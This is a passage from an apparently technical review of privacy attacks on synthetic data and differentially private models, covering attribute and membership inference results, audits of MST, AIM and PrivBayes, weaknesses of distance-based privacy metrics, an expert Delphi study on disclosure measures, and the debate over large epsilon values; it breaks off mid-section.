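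In this example, a healthy person has a weight of 100/90, or about 1.11, and a person with diabetes has a weight of 10. Each group's weights add up to 100, so guessing "no" for everybody scores 100 out of 200, or 50%. An attack that is right about 81 of the healthy people and 4 of those with diabetes is only 85% accurate, but it scores (90 + 40)/200, or 65%. The score is the average of the success rates for each possible value, not the share of people guessed correctly.

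The table gives scores for 10,000 people from the Adult census income dataset. The attacker knew each person's age, sex, race, native country, education and marital status, and guessed the other nine columns. Always guessing the most common value scores about 10%.

| Published table | Random forest | CoBP-RA |
|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| TabDDPM, no differential privacy | 38.9% | 40.4% |
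| Synthpop, no differential privacy | 28.8% | 30.7% |
| MST, epsilon 1,000 | 25.4% | 26.1% |
| MST, epsilon 10 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| MST, epsilon 1 | 22.1% | 23.5% |
| MST, epsilon 0.1 | 16.0% | 16.1% |

The better attack raises the score by at most two points in any row, while the choice of method changes it by more than thirty. The score also depends on how much the attacker already knows. The random forest's average score over all the methods was 15.5 points lower with three known columns than with six, but only 2.7 points higher with ten than with six.

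A weak attack can hide the differences between methods, though the choice among competent attacks matters little. An outside test supports the first point. In NIST's 2025 Collaborative Research Cycle, teams attacked tables made from Arizona census records. Each table had 18 hidden columns, for a maximum score of 1,800. The winning team, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, scored 1,078 on rank swapping with its best submission, 349 on MST at an epsilon of 1 and 338 on MST at an epsilon of 10. The second-placed team scored between 242 and 248 on all nine tables, so its results alone would have made rank swapping look as safe as MST.

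### Why the risk levels off near an epsilon of 10

The researchers varied epsilon from 0.1 to 1,000 for the six private synthesisers. The table shows how many points the attack score gained on the Adult data, averaged over a random forest, CoBP-RA and naive Bayes, a classifier that considers each known column separately.

| Synthesiser | From 0.1 to 10 | Part of that gain from 1 to 10 | From 10 to 1,000 |
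|---|---|---|---|
| MST | +8.6 | +3.4 | +0.8 |
| AIM | +7.8 | +2.5 | no figure |
| PrivBayes | +8.3 | +2.8 | −0.8 |
| PrivSyn | +6.4 | +3.1 | +0.1 |
| MWEM-PGM | +6.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| PrivateGSD | +7.8 | +3.7 | +2.2 |

Raising epsilon from 10 to 1,000 therefore helped the attacker little or not at all in most cases. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock explain this by what each synthesiser can represent. MST, for example, measures pairs of columns that form a tree. The Adult data have 15 columns, so the tree contains 14 of the 105 possible pairs. A larger epsilon makes those 14 measurements more accurate but adds no new pairs. MST's average error over pairs of columns, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.158 at an epsilon of 0.1 to 0.039 at 10, and then only to 0.037 at 1,000. The published table barely changes beyond 10, so the attacker has little more to learn from it.

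The exceptions fit this account. PrivateGSD does not depend on a tree, and its error on pairs of columns kept falling, from 0.067 at an epsilon of 1 to 0.003 at 1,000. Naive Bayes uses this pairwise information, and its score on PrivateGSD rose from 18.9% to 24.6% as epsilon increased beyond 10. The random forest, which uses combinations of several columns, gained at most one point. The naive Bayes score on AIM also kept rising, since AIM measures larger marginals when it has more budget.

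About three quarters of the steep rise in the average score between an epsilon of 0.1 and 10 comes from one of the nine hidden columns, the number of years of education. Recovering this column harms nobody, because it is just another code for the education level that the attacker already knows. Its score, averaged over five attacks on MST, rose from 22.0% to 79.6% over that range. Larger budgets did not help attackers infer income. The score for income, which has two possible values and so a baseline of 50%, was 59.5% at an epsilon of 0.1, 58.8% at 10 and 59.3% at 1,000.

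Attacks found even less in the diabetes survey. A nearest-neighbour attack, which copies the answer from the most similar synthetic person, went from 42.2% to 44.2% over the full range of epsilon tested for MST, against a baseline of 42.5%. Most of the survey's columns are yes-or-no answers, and MST's tree of column pairs keeps few of the many weak links between them. AIM and PrivateGSD, which preserve more of those links, reached about 48% at an epsilon of 1,000.

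The plateau is an empirical pattern in marginal-based synthesisers and has not been proven. The experiments did not include neural generators trained with DP-SGD or language models that write tables, which have no fixed list of marginals to limit what they can store.

### Memorised, or predictable from the population?

A correct guess about someone's income may mean that the table retains information from that person's record, or only that similar people tend to earn similar amounts. To distinguish these cases, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ran each attack on people in the training data and on held-out people from the same population. A higher score on the training group is evidence of memorisation.

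This test used 1,000 people from the Adult data and an attacker who knew everything about them except income. The scores are averages over three attacks.

| Published table | People in the data | People held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell suppression | 92.8% | 72.8% | +20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4% | 72.9% | +13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4% | 68.3% | +13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7% | 72.1% | +1.6 |
| MST, epsilon 1 | 54.9% | 54.7% | +0.2 |
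| MST, epsilon 1,000 | 59.9% | 58.9% | +1.0 |
| PrivateGSD, epsilon 1 | 56.5% | 54.4% | +2.1 |
| PrivateGSD, epsilon 1,000 | 59.8% | 58.6% | +1.2 |

Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal equally much about people outside the training data, but TabDDPM reveals far more about people in it, even though every row it publishes is artificial. This is probably because a large network trained on 1,000 rows has room to store individual ones. On the diabetes survey, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1% with 1,000 training rows to 47.7% with 100,000.

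None of the six private synthesisers had a gap that the researchers could distinguish from zero, even at an epsilon of 1,000, where the proof sets no useful limit. This is probably because a synthesiser that records only counts over a few columns cannot store a complete row, even without noise.

The test uses only five training samples, however, and the 95% confidence interval for MST at an epsilon of 1,000 runs from −4.5 to +6.5 points, so it would not detect a modest leak. An average over everyone can also hide a few people whose records leak badly. A breakdown by person partly addresses this. Against TabDDPM, the random forest did 3.4 times as well on the 10% of people with the most unusual quasi-identifiers as on the rest. Against MST, it did about equally well on both groups at an epsilon of 1 and 1.3 times as well on the unusual people at 1,000.

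The gap shows the publisher whether the table leaks individual records. But a correct guess about someone's income may harm them just as much if it comes from general patterns, so a high score matters even when the gap is small.

### Membership keeps getting easier

Membership inference behaves differently as epsilon grows. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAMA-MIA, an attack on MST, PrivBayes and PrivateGSD. It exploits knowledge of which synthesiser produced the table, which made it more accurate than other leading attacks and orders of magnitude faster. It won SNAKE, a competition for attacks on private synthetic data. According to the 2026 paper, its success against MST and PrivateGSD kept growing up to an epsilon of 1,000. *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) had already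 presented two membership attacks on such methods, both based on the same heuristic.

Golob, Pentyala and De Cock argue that recovering a record takes much more information than detecting it. The same reasoning applies to neural networks. Suppose the data contains only one widow under 20. With heavy noise, an attacker can't tell whether a marginal's count for that group is zero or one. At an epsilon of 1,000, the noise nearly vanishes and the difference can show in the synthetic table. An attacker who already knows the woman's whole record can then test whether it was in the data, but one trying to guess her income still learns only that the data includes a young widow.

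Generic membership attacks missed this. The researchers tried two that measure how close a person's record is to the nearest synthetic row, and a third that assumes members' records can be reconstructed more accurately. All three had an AUC of about 50% against MST at every budget tested, and between 49% and 56% against the other private synthesisers tested. An auditor using only these attacks would have seen almost no difference between an epsilon of 1 and an epsilon of 1,000.

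The two kinds of attack also expose different people. For TabDDPM, the reconstruction score and a distance score disagreed on whether 3,269 of 10,000 members were in the more exposed half. Two unrelated scores would disagree on about 5,000. The people placed in that half only by the distance score tended to be typical, and the model had nearly copied their rows. Those placed there only by the reconstruction score were less typical, more often women and members of racial minorities, and the model had learned them without copying.

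### Audits with worst-case tables

All these experiments used realistic data. To see how much a synthesiser can leak, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro audited six programs with datasets designed to expose one record in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). The programs were two versions each of MST, PrivBayes and DPWGAN, a neural generator trained with added noise. For every experiment, they generated 10,000 models, some with the target record and some without, and trained a classifier on most of them to tell the two groups apart.

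The worst-case datasets were very small. Some had only two people besides the target and three columns, which left few other records to mask the target's. In others, the attacker had to tell whether the target appeared once or twice. The most effective design depended on the program. At a claimed epsilon of 4, one version of PrivBayes had an empirical epsilon of 1.38 when the target was either absent or present, and 2.64 when it appeared once or twice. The attacker knew both candidate datasets but saw only the synthetic table.

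When the attacker saw only the published synthetic table, the audit of MST measured an empirical epsilon of zero for every worst-case dataset. When the attacker could also see the noisy marginals inside the model, the empirical epsilon was 3.10 out of a possible 4. The zero does not show that the published table hid the record, since the attack might have been too weak to find it.

Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, showed that weak attacks at least partly explain why audits had found less leakage than the privacy accounting allows. They fitted 5,000 models to ten identical rows of all zeros and another 5,000 to the same rows plus a target row of all ones, with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.01. They estimated mu at 0.43, close to the 0.45 implied by the synthesisers' accounting. An attacker who saw only the synthetic table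 did as well when the model used pairs of columns.

Earlier audits at this epsilon had reported a lower bound of zero partly because of how they set the attack's threshold. They used the threshold with the highest leakage estimate on a validation set. This can select a threshold that is far too low, which produces too many false positives and reduces the lower bound to zero. Ganev and colleagues used the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, which was much more stable.

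The match between 0.43 and 0.45 means that, for this dataset, the noise gives little more protection than the proof guarantees. The audit fixed the choice of marginals in advance, so it did not test how MST and AIM select them, and its estimate is a Bayesian bound without the usual 95% guarantee. It also covers only a small epsilon, but the noise is Gaussian at every budget, so the same attack should become almost perfect once mu reaches about 6, even if the reconstruction curve is flat. Real tables have thousands of rows instead of eleven, which helps protect most people, but it helps much less if someone is the only person in the data with a particular value.

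MST and AIM also add somewhat more noise than the requested epsilon and delta require. They convert epsilon and delta into rho, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, with a conservative formula. Converting directly would allow a mu of about 0.53 instead of 0.45.

### Errors that no epsilon covers

Annamalai and colleagues also found leaks unrelated to the size of epsilon. Four of the six programs read the list of possible categories, or the smallest and largest values, from the private data without adding noise. If a town has one bishop and the synthetic table's list of occupations includes "bishop", anyone can infer that the bishop's record was in the data. The query-based attack, which compares the answers to counting questions about the target, often detected such leaks with an AUC of at least 95%.

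One version of DPWGAN reused the same random seed each time, which made its noise predictable and removed the protection entirely. Another went through NIST's 2018 competition with an error in its rule for stopping training. A developer who raises epsilon from 1 to 100 knows that the guarantee has weakened, but these errors leave the reported epsilon unchanged, so only a code inspection or a strong audit would reveal them.

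### A health dataset released with AIM

The LEMURS study at the University of Vermont followed about 600 first-year students, who wore rings that measured sleep and heart rate and answered weekly questions about stress and anxiety. In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) first showed that removing names was not enough to protect privacy when releasing the data. They linked four rows in the ring data to rows in the survey data by matching the week, the stress score and the approximate hours of sleep.

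They then used AIM to make synthetic versions of both tables at epsilons from 1 to 100. To judge usefulness, they trained a model to predict stress from the survey answers and measured R², the share of the variation in stress the model explains.

| Epsilon | R² on the survey data | Attack results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.386 | not attacked |
| 2 | 0.606 | not attacked |
| 5 | 0.680 | not attacked |
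| 10 | 0.693 | close to guessing for eight records |
| 20 | 0.641 | not attacked |
| 50 | 0.726 | not attacked |
| 100 | 0.733 | not attacked |
| Original data | 0.710 | four records linked |

The team recommended an epsilon of 5 because the synthetic data already had most of its usefulness at that level, though it did not preserve every finding. In the original ring data, each extra hour of sleep above a student's own average was associated with a stress score 0.90 points lower, but at an epsilon of 5 the difference was only 0.32.

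Ghasemizade and colleagues tested privacy by running a membership attack at an epsilon of 10 on the eight rows that had taken part in the linkage, four from each table. The attacker knew the target's values, had a random half of the real data and could run AIM repeatedly. The attack labelled the target a member if the nearest synthetic row was close enough. For six of the eight records, the ROC curve followed the diagonal that random guessing gives. The attack did slightly better than guessing on one of the other two and worse on the other. Ghasemizade and colleagues give no AUC figures. They concluded that an epsilon of 5 is a fairly conservative choice, since the attack failed even at 10.

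The test is too weak to support that conclusion. In the audits of Annamalai and colleagues, a nearest-row attack of the same kind missed nine of the sixteen violations that the query-based attack caught, often with an AUC near 50%. The eight students were also chosen because their rows could be linked across two tables, which does not mean they are easy to detect in a synthetic one. Nobody tried an attack designed for marginal-based synthesisers, or tried to predict a student's anxiety score from facts a roommate would know.

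AIM's standard privacy guarantee covers one row, but students answered the survey every week. Unless the developers limited or accounted for repeated rows, a student with ten rows has an epsilon of up to 50 for their whole participation, not 5.

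## Which disclosure metrics for synthetic data can be trusted?

Few publishers of synthetic tables run attacks as demanding as those in the previous section. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers on synthetic medical data, in which 78 papers used the data to protect privacy but only 39 measured privacy. Publishers who do measure privacy usually rely on scores that compare the synthetic table with the real one, without running an attack.

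### Distance to the closest record

The most common score is the distance to closest record (DCR). It measures how far each synthetic row is from the most similar row in the training data, usually by combining numerical differences with a count of the categories that differ. If many synthetic rows are very close to training rows, the generator may have copied those training rows.

Some synthetic records will lie close to training records because typical people resemble each other. To measure how much closeness is normal, developers set aside a holdout set of real records before training and measure how close those lie to the training data. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting pass-or-fail test, which compares the 5th percentile of the holdout records' distances to the training data with the 5th percentile of the synthetic records' distances. For example,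 if 5% of the holdout records lie within 0.8 of a training record, the synthetic table passes as long as no more than 5% of its rows lie that close.

Many publishers add two similar checks. One counts exact matches, and the synthetic table passes if it shares no more rows with the training data than the holdout set does. The other divides each synthetic row's distance to its nearest real record by its distance to the second nearest. A low ratio means that the row is much closer to one person's record than to anyone else's.

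*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services and the synthetic data company MOSTLY AI among the firms that have used such scores to support privacy claims. The paper that introduced TabDDPM evaluated the model's privacy only by distance. But as the previous section described, attackers predicted the incomes of people in TabDDPM's training data much better than those of people outside it.

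### Tables that passed and still leaked

Yao and colleagues tested the scores on three older generators and two diffusion models. The older ones were IndHist, which samples each column separately; BayNet, which learns dependencies between columns; and CTGAN, which trains one neural network to imitate the data and another to spot the imitations. They ran each on census incomes (the Adult data), a Portuguese bank's marketing records and the UK census.

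For each of the nine combinations, they attacked 100 records that a separate vulnerability score ranked as most exposed. The attack trains 1,000 shadow generators per target, half of them on data that includes the target's record. It counts how many synthetic rows match the target on random sets of columns, and a classifier learns to predict from these counts whether the target was in the training data. Repeating the test on new generators gives an AUC for each target.

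In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic table passed all three checks. In the other two, both using BayNet, 12% of the UK census tables and 0.4% of the bank tables failed at least one. In most combinations, the attack still reached an AUC of at least 60% for a large share of the targets, and at least 80% for some. For a Gaussian mechanism with a delta of 0.00001, an AUC of 80% is possible only if epsilon is above 5. On the UK census, the attack did equally well when the researchers excluded the tables that had failed.

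The diffusion models were TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM, a version for linked tables. The researchers trained ten of each, and all 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test. An attack that used only the synthetic data found more than 5% of members in most of these datasets, and over 10% in some, without flagging any of the 200 non-members. An attack with access to the model found over 20% of members in each of the ten TabDDPM datasets. With only 200 non-members, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but even then the attack would be far better than guessing.

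Some developers compare generators by average distance instead of applying a pass mark. In the four comparisons on diffusion models, larger distances did not reliably go with weaker attacks. The correlations between distance and attack strength were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03, when a useful metric would give a strongly negative value. Each correlation comes from only ten datasets, so the positive values may be due to chance. Changing the pass mark didn't help either, since every BayNet table made from the Adult data passed at every percentile from 0 to 10.

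### What distance scores miss

One record explains much of the failure. Yao and colleagues examined the person with the highest AUC among the older generators, which was 94% for tables that CTGAN made from the Adult data. This person is the only one in the dataset whose native country is "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in 92% of the synthetic tables when the record was in the training data and in none when it was not. Anyone who knows the person's native country can therefore check membership by searching a synthetic table for that value.

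The distance score did not reflect this leak because it gives every column the same weight. Adult has 15 columns, so agreement on one hardly changes the distance. The synthetic rows containing the rare value were not the closest to the target. This is the same kind of leak as in the previous section, where the bishop's occupation appeared in the list of categories.

Matching on every column also weakens attacks. Pilgram and colleagues simulated membership attacks on ten health datasets with 20 columns each. Their attacker accused a person if some synthetic row matched that person on a chosen set of columns, and they tried all 1,048,575 possible sets. On average, attacks became less successful as they used more columns. Even with the best set of each size, success fell sharply when the attacker had to match all 20 columns, because a synthetic row rarely agrees with a real one on everything.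 Using every column can therefore underestimate the risk, although it may look like the most cautious assumption.

The scores can also raise false alarms. Pilgram and colleagues give the example of a table of 1,000 people with two yes-or-no columns. Only four different rows are possible, so any synthetic version consists of exact copies, but each copy matches about 250 people and identifies none of them. Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026), in *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, conclude that exact matches do not prove memorisation and that their absence does not prove privacy.

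Distance scores respond to wholesale copying. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom work at the synthetic data company Aindo, tested metrics on deliberate leaks by adding a growing share of the training records to a table of real records from outside the training set. Their version of DCR was close to 0 with no training records added and reached 1 with all of them added.

They also overtrained a transformer-based generator on Texas hospital records until its validation loss had doubled. Only 1.6% of the synthetic rows were exact copies, so an exact-match check alone would have missed most of the copying. However, DCR rose to 0.48 and a singling-out attack scored 0.67. That attack looks for unusual combinations of values in the synthetic table and guesses that exactly one real person has each combination.

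The attack and the distance score also gave conflicting results for AIM. On the Texas records, the singling-out score rose from 0.007 at the strictest privacy setting to 0.128 at an epsilon of 100, while DCR stayed at its minimum. The synthetic data were of poor quality in this experiment, so this is weak evidence about AIM, but it is another case in which an attack detected something that a distance score did not.

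Passing a distance test is therefore little reason to release a table, although failing one is a good reason to investigate it. Publishing the scores can also help an attacker. According to Yao and colleagues, Georgi Ganev and Emiliano De Cristofaro showed in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2025) that data protected by such tests can be open to reconstruction. Their attacker recovered entire training records by repeatedly asking the generator for rows with chosen values and querying the metrics. These are strong assumptions, but some access of this kind is plausible when a company offers its generator as an online service. The scores are calculated from the real data without noise, so an attacker can learn from each one how close a guess is to a real person's record. For the same reason, a developer who releases only the differentially private tables that pass such a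 test has used the real data in a step that epsilon does not cover.

### What thirteen experts agreed on

Pilgram and colleagues ran a Delphi study to try to settle which measures to use. In a Delphi study, experts score statements anonymously, see how the group voted and score them again. The researchers invited 20 people, mostly from the editorial board of one data privacy journal and the committee of one conference, and 13 took part. The panel scored eleven statements on a five-point scale over three rounds in 2024, and the study ended when the votes had stopped changing. The researchers considered a statement to have consensus if the middle half of its votes spanned no more than one point.

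The panel considered these recommendations:

1. Assume that the attacker knows the quasi-identifiers. The owner of the data decides which columns these are, and in some settings they may include all of them.
2. When evaluating a trained generator, report results for single synthetic datasets and for several from the same generator.
3. Score all records, not a preselected group of "vulnerable" ones.
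4. Do not report similarity scores on their own as a measure of privacy.
5. Measure membership disclosure only if an attacker who already knows that the target belongs to the sampled population would learn something new.
6. Report the F1 score of a membership attack relative to that of an attacker who guesses.
7. Use 0.2 as a starting point for judging this relative score.
8. Count a correct prediction as attribute disclosure only for people in the data. Harm to others needs a broader ethical framework.
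9. Compare predictions about people in the data with predictions about people outside it.
10. Treat a large difference between the two groups as unacceptable only if the predictions are also accurate in absolute terms.
11. Do not use epsilon to report disclosure risk unless it is close to 0, and test private synthetic data with the same measures as any other.

The panel's consensus was to agree with all of them except the 0.2 starting point, about which it was uncertain. Some panellists thought any default would discourage publishers from considering their own circumstances, and others saw too little evidence for this number. Two of the 13 disagreed with using quasi-identifiers because the choice of columns is subjective and somebody could know the values in almost any column.

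The panel called epsilon "not an adequate metric" unless it is "close to 0". The panel's reasoning is that a large epsilon does not show how well the data are protected, because its practical effect depends on the algorithm, the noise and the data. A hospital that releases a table with an epsilon of 10 would have to run the same membership and attribute tests as one that added no noise.

Two panellists were uncertain because they thought the statement should ask for a small epsilon rather than one close to 0. Pilgram and colleagues reply that there is no consensus on what counts as small. The papers they cite treat values of 0.1, 1, 3, 4 and 10 as low or acceptable, and deployed systems use values from 0.1 to more than 18.

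The objection still has some force, because at an epsilon of 1 the Gaussian limit of about 55% on an attack's balanced accuracy is a stronger assurance than any test of a finished table can give. But the panel could have recommended testing more broadly. Even a table with an epsilon of 0.1 is worth testing, because four of the six private programs that Annamalai and colleagues audited leaked through mistakes that the epsilon guarantee doesn't cover.

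### Membership measured against a guess

The F1 score combines an attack's precision, the share of its accusations that are correct, with its recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The score depends heavily on how many of the tested people are members. An attacker who accuses everybody has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to p, the share of members, so

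F_naive = 2p / (1 + p)

The panel therefore recommends the relative score

F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

which is 0 for an attack no better than accusing everybody and 1 for a perfect attack.

Suppose the training data contain 20% of a town's residents, and the attacker tests 1,000 residents, of whom 200 are members. Accusing all of them gives an F_naive of 0.4/1.2, or 0.33. With the synthetic table, the attacker accuses 200 people and is right about 100. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5 and

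F_rel = (0.5 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.25

This is slightly above the anchor of 0.2 that left the panel uncertain.

Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, which would make F_naive 0.67. For the same town, such a test would describe an attacker who starts with far better odds than a real one. Sometimes guessing alone is accurate enough to be a concern. In a study that Pilgram and colleagues cite, one clinical trial included 57% of the people who could have been in it, so F_naive was 0.73 before anybody released any data.

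F_rel can seriously understate the privacy risk when an attack exposes only a few people. Suppose another attacker accuses only 20 of the 1,000 residents and is right every time. Recall is 10%, F1 is 0.18 and F_rel is −0.23, which suggests that the attack is worse than useless, even though 20 people have certainly lost their privacy. Evaluators prefer the TPR at a low FPR because it detects such attacks.

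Pilgram and colleagues recognise the problem in their background report and suggest using F0.5, a variant that gives precision more weight, when the attacker wants to be sure about a few people. In this example, F0.5 raises F_rel to 0.16, which is still below the 0.2 anchor, so a publisher who followed the anchor would release the table.

Membership tests usually draw both members and non-members from the same population as the training data, so they may not measure the harm that motivates them. Researchers often give the example of a table of HIV patients, where membership reveals the diagnosis. But the usual test on this table would include only people with HIV, so identifying the members would reveal nothing about the diagnosis.

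Pilgram and colleagues simulated how the pool of possible targets affects a membership attack's precision, using a training set of 1,000 people drawn from an estimated 2,172 young people with HIV in Ottawa. When the attacker chose targets from those 2,172, 46% of the membership accusations were correct. When the attacker chose from all 322,835 young residents, 0.3% were correct. The attack matched only age and sex and did no better than chance, so both figures equal the share of members among the possible targets. A stronger attack could be much more precise, especially about a person with a rare value.

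### Attributes measured against people outside the data

Pilgram and colleagues illustrate the difference between a leak from someone's record and a general pattern with a long-running American study that linked smoking to fatal diseases. Because of the findings, smokers might later pay more for insurance whether or not they took part, so the panel does not count this as disclosure.

To find how much of an attacker's success depends on the target's record being in the training data, an evaluator can train two generators, one with the record and one without, and compare the attacker's success on each. This is too slow to do for every record in a large table. A common shortcut, which Golob, Pentyala and De Cock used, is to take the attacker's success on held-out people as the baseline.

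Anonymeter, a software tool that Giomi and colleagues published in 2023, uses the same baseline for three attacks. Besides singling people out and inferring hidden values, it tests whether an attacker who holds two separate parts of a person's record can use the synthetic table to link them. It reports

R = (success on members − success on non-members) / (1 − success on non-members)

If an attacker is right about 95% of members and 90% of non-members, R is 0.5. Pilgram and colleagues object that R penalises useful data, because the attacker's success on the two groups differs by only five points and the high baseline shows that the table has preserved real patterns. They prefer to use the difference itself, and suggest 0.15 as a possible limit when the evaluator measures success by AUC.

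The two versions can lead to opposite decisions. In Golob, Pentyala and De Cock's test, the gap for TabDDPM was 13.5 points over a baseline of 72.9%. That difference, 0.135, is just under the 0.15 limit, but R is 0.5, well above the 0.2 limit that some researchers use for ratios. Their score is not an AUC, so the 0.15 limit does not strictly apply, but a publisher could choose whichever formula gives the more convenient answer. Reporting both success rates avoids this.

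R also has to be compared with its value on a table that contains none of the training records. When Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested such tables, Anonymeter's inference attack still scored 0.08 on Adult, 0.13 on the Texas records and 0.22 on the 1940 US census. A limit of 0.2 would have wrongly rejected the census table.

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues describe another way to remove the effect of general patterns. The evaluator replaces the target's hidden value with a random one before training the generator, then attacks. If the attacker recovers the random value more often than chance, the synthetic table must contain information specific to that record, because population patterns can't predict a random value. This works like a canary, but changes one value instead of inserting a whole record.

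The panel's requirement that predictions also be accurate in absolute terms is reasonable for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues compare two attackers, one with an AUC of 40% for members and 10% for non-members, the other with 90% and 60%. The difference is 30 points in both cases, but only the second attacker learns anything reliable about members. The requirement works less well when a column has many possible values. The attacker in the earlier example who correctly guessed 2% of a bank's four-digit codes has low accuracy by ordinary standards, but exposes about 2,000 customers.

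### Everyone, or the most exposed?

The panel wants evaluators to score every record without choosing vulnerable ones first. Many security researchers instead pick outliers and attack those, arguing that an average hides the people at greatest risk.

Pilgram and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict who is vulnerable. A person with a rare diagnosis may be well protected, because an attacker who looks at similar people will guess the common diagnosis. Researchers also sometimes call a record vulnerable because its disclosure would do harm, even though the harm doesn't affect how likely disclosure is.

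The results of Yao and colleagues partly support this. They repeated the attack for one combination, BayNet on the Adult data, and attacked all 1,000 training records instead of the 100 that the vulnerability score had selected. The AUC was at least 80% for 54 people and at least 60% for 200. With about 1,000 test generators per person, chance alone would almost never produce an AUC of 60%. The score did better than random choice, but it missed a substantial share of the exposed people.

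So both sides have reason to avoid relying on preselection, and the panel's background report also recommends scoring every record before looking for the worst case. They still disagree about which attacks to run. Yao and colleagues want publishers to use the strongest membership attacks. Their attack needs 1,000 shadow generators for each person, or about a million for a training set of 1,000. The background report rejects measures that are too slow to run on every record, and considers most shadow-model attacks unrealistic because the attacker needs a large amount of similar data. In practice, this leaves the panel running quick matching attacks on every record, which may miss leaks that a slower attack would find.

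An evaluator could combine the approaches by running a quick attack on everyone and a strong one on a random sample and on the records that look most exposed. In the BayNet experiment, a random sample of 100 people would have contained about five of the 54 with an AUC of at least 80%, and fewer than one in 200 such samples would have missed them all. If only one person among 1,000 were exposed, the sample would usually miss them, so finding them would depend on the quick attack or the vulnerability score. The evaluator can then report the average and the number of people who exceed a given AUC. Neither Yao and colleagues nor the panel proposes how many exposed people would be too many.

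## Is a large epsilon better than no guarantee?

A developer who cannot get a useful model at a small epsilon has three main choices: use differential privacy with an epsilon too large to guarantee much privacy, use a defence without a proven guarantee, or rely on ordinary techniques for preventing overfitting. Many attacks have failed against models with a very large epsilon. That alone does not favour the first choice, because the same attacks may also fail against models protected in the other two ways.

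### The argument for a finite bound

Ted argues that organisations that reject a large epsilon rarely keep the data to themselves. Instead, they fall back on an older method such as k-anonymity, which blurs a table until each person shares their quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. Such methods put no limit on what an attacker can learn, so Ted prefers a large epsilon to an infinite one. John Abowd, a former chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, sees a finite epsilon as a first step, after which an organisation can work on lowering it.

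Ted also gives practical reasons to prefer a large epsilon to no guarantee. Attacks have done surprisingly badly against differential privacy even at large epsilons, while researchers keep breaking the older methods. If somebody does find a good attack, the developer can lower epsilon until the guarantee is meaningful again. With k-anonymity, by contrast, raising k from 20 to 30 does not stop an attacker who compares two overlapping releases. An organisation that deploys differential privacy also learns how to do it, and may manage a stricter setting next time.

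At the largest epsilons, a finite bound by itself guarantees almost nothing. One of the models discussed below has an epsilon of 3,558, which constrains only an attacker who wrongly labels fewer than one in 10^1545 non-members as members. Being able to lower epsilon is an advantage, but it protects only future releases, since nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Lowering epsilon also reduces accuracy. The model with an epsilon of 3,558 classifies 88% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the 2022 benchmark for training from scratch reached 81% at an epsilon of 8.

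Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, object that developers who loosen the guarantee to keep accuracy no longer know in advance how private their model is. They would have to test this by experiment, and they seldom do. Ted answers that the older methods make the risk easier to ignore, whereas an epsilon of 42 at least shows that the guarantee is weak. That helps readers who see the number and know that it is high, but a patient who hears only that a hospital's model "uses differential privacy" is reassured without learning that the guarantee is weak.

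### Protection that does not come from the noise

DP-SGD gives a finite epsilon only if noise is added, but its other changes to training can also protect against attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that clipping alone weakened LiRA considerably. *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023) reports that clipping gradients to a length of 10 without adding noise cut the share of members that an attack found from 14.4% to 3.9%, while accuracy fell by less than 1%. Developers using DP-SGD also replace the usual normalisation layer and often train for fewer passes through the data. Any of these changes can reduce memorisation. If they account for most of the protection, a developer could drop the noise and lose little protection against known attacks, although epsilon would no longer be finite.

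Noor and colleagues found that their language models still printed often-repeated secrets after training with clipping alone but not after training at an epsilon of 5, which suggests that the noise matters. To settle whether a large epsilon beats the alternatives, researchers have to compare models of equal accuracy under equally strong attacks.

### Five defences without a proof

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, made such a comparison on CIFAR-10. They took five defences that have no guarantee and looked at how researchers had evaluated methods of this kind. They name three faults:

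1. Evaluators measure an attack's success over a whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data, and nothing else. In a test on 50,000 people, the attacker's TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 1 in 50,000, so the defence would look almost perfectly private although that person has no privacy at all.
2. Evaluators use weak attacks, or strong ones that they have not adapted to the defence.
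3. Evaluators compare their defence with a poor version of DP-SGD. None of the evaluations that Aerni and colleagues examined included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, largely because evaluators insisted on a moderate epsilon. A defence with no guarantee has no need to beat one with a meaningful guarantee, so the fair rival is DP-SGD with as little noise as it takes to match the defence's accuracy.

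The first fault also distorts results on real data. Aerni and colleagues measured LiRA's success on each CIFAR-10 image separately, using 20,000 models trained without a defence. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack found 4% of members overall but found the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

Since few evaluators can train 20,000 models, Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records. They trained 64 models for each defence. Each canary was in the training data of half the models, and the other 49,500 images were in the training data of all 64. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models. For defences with adjustable privacy settings, they chose the most private settings that kept accuracy at 88% or more.

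They also looked for the weak point of each defence:

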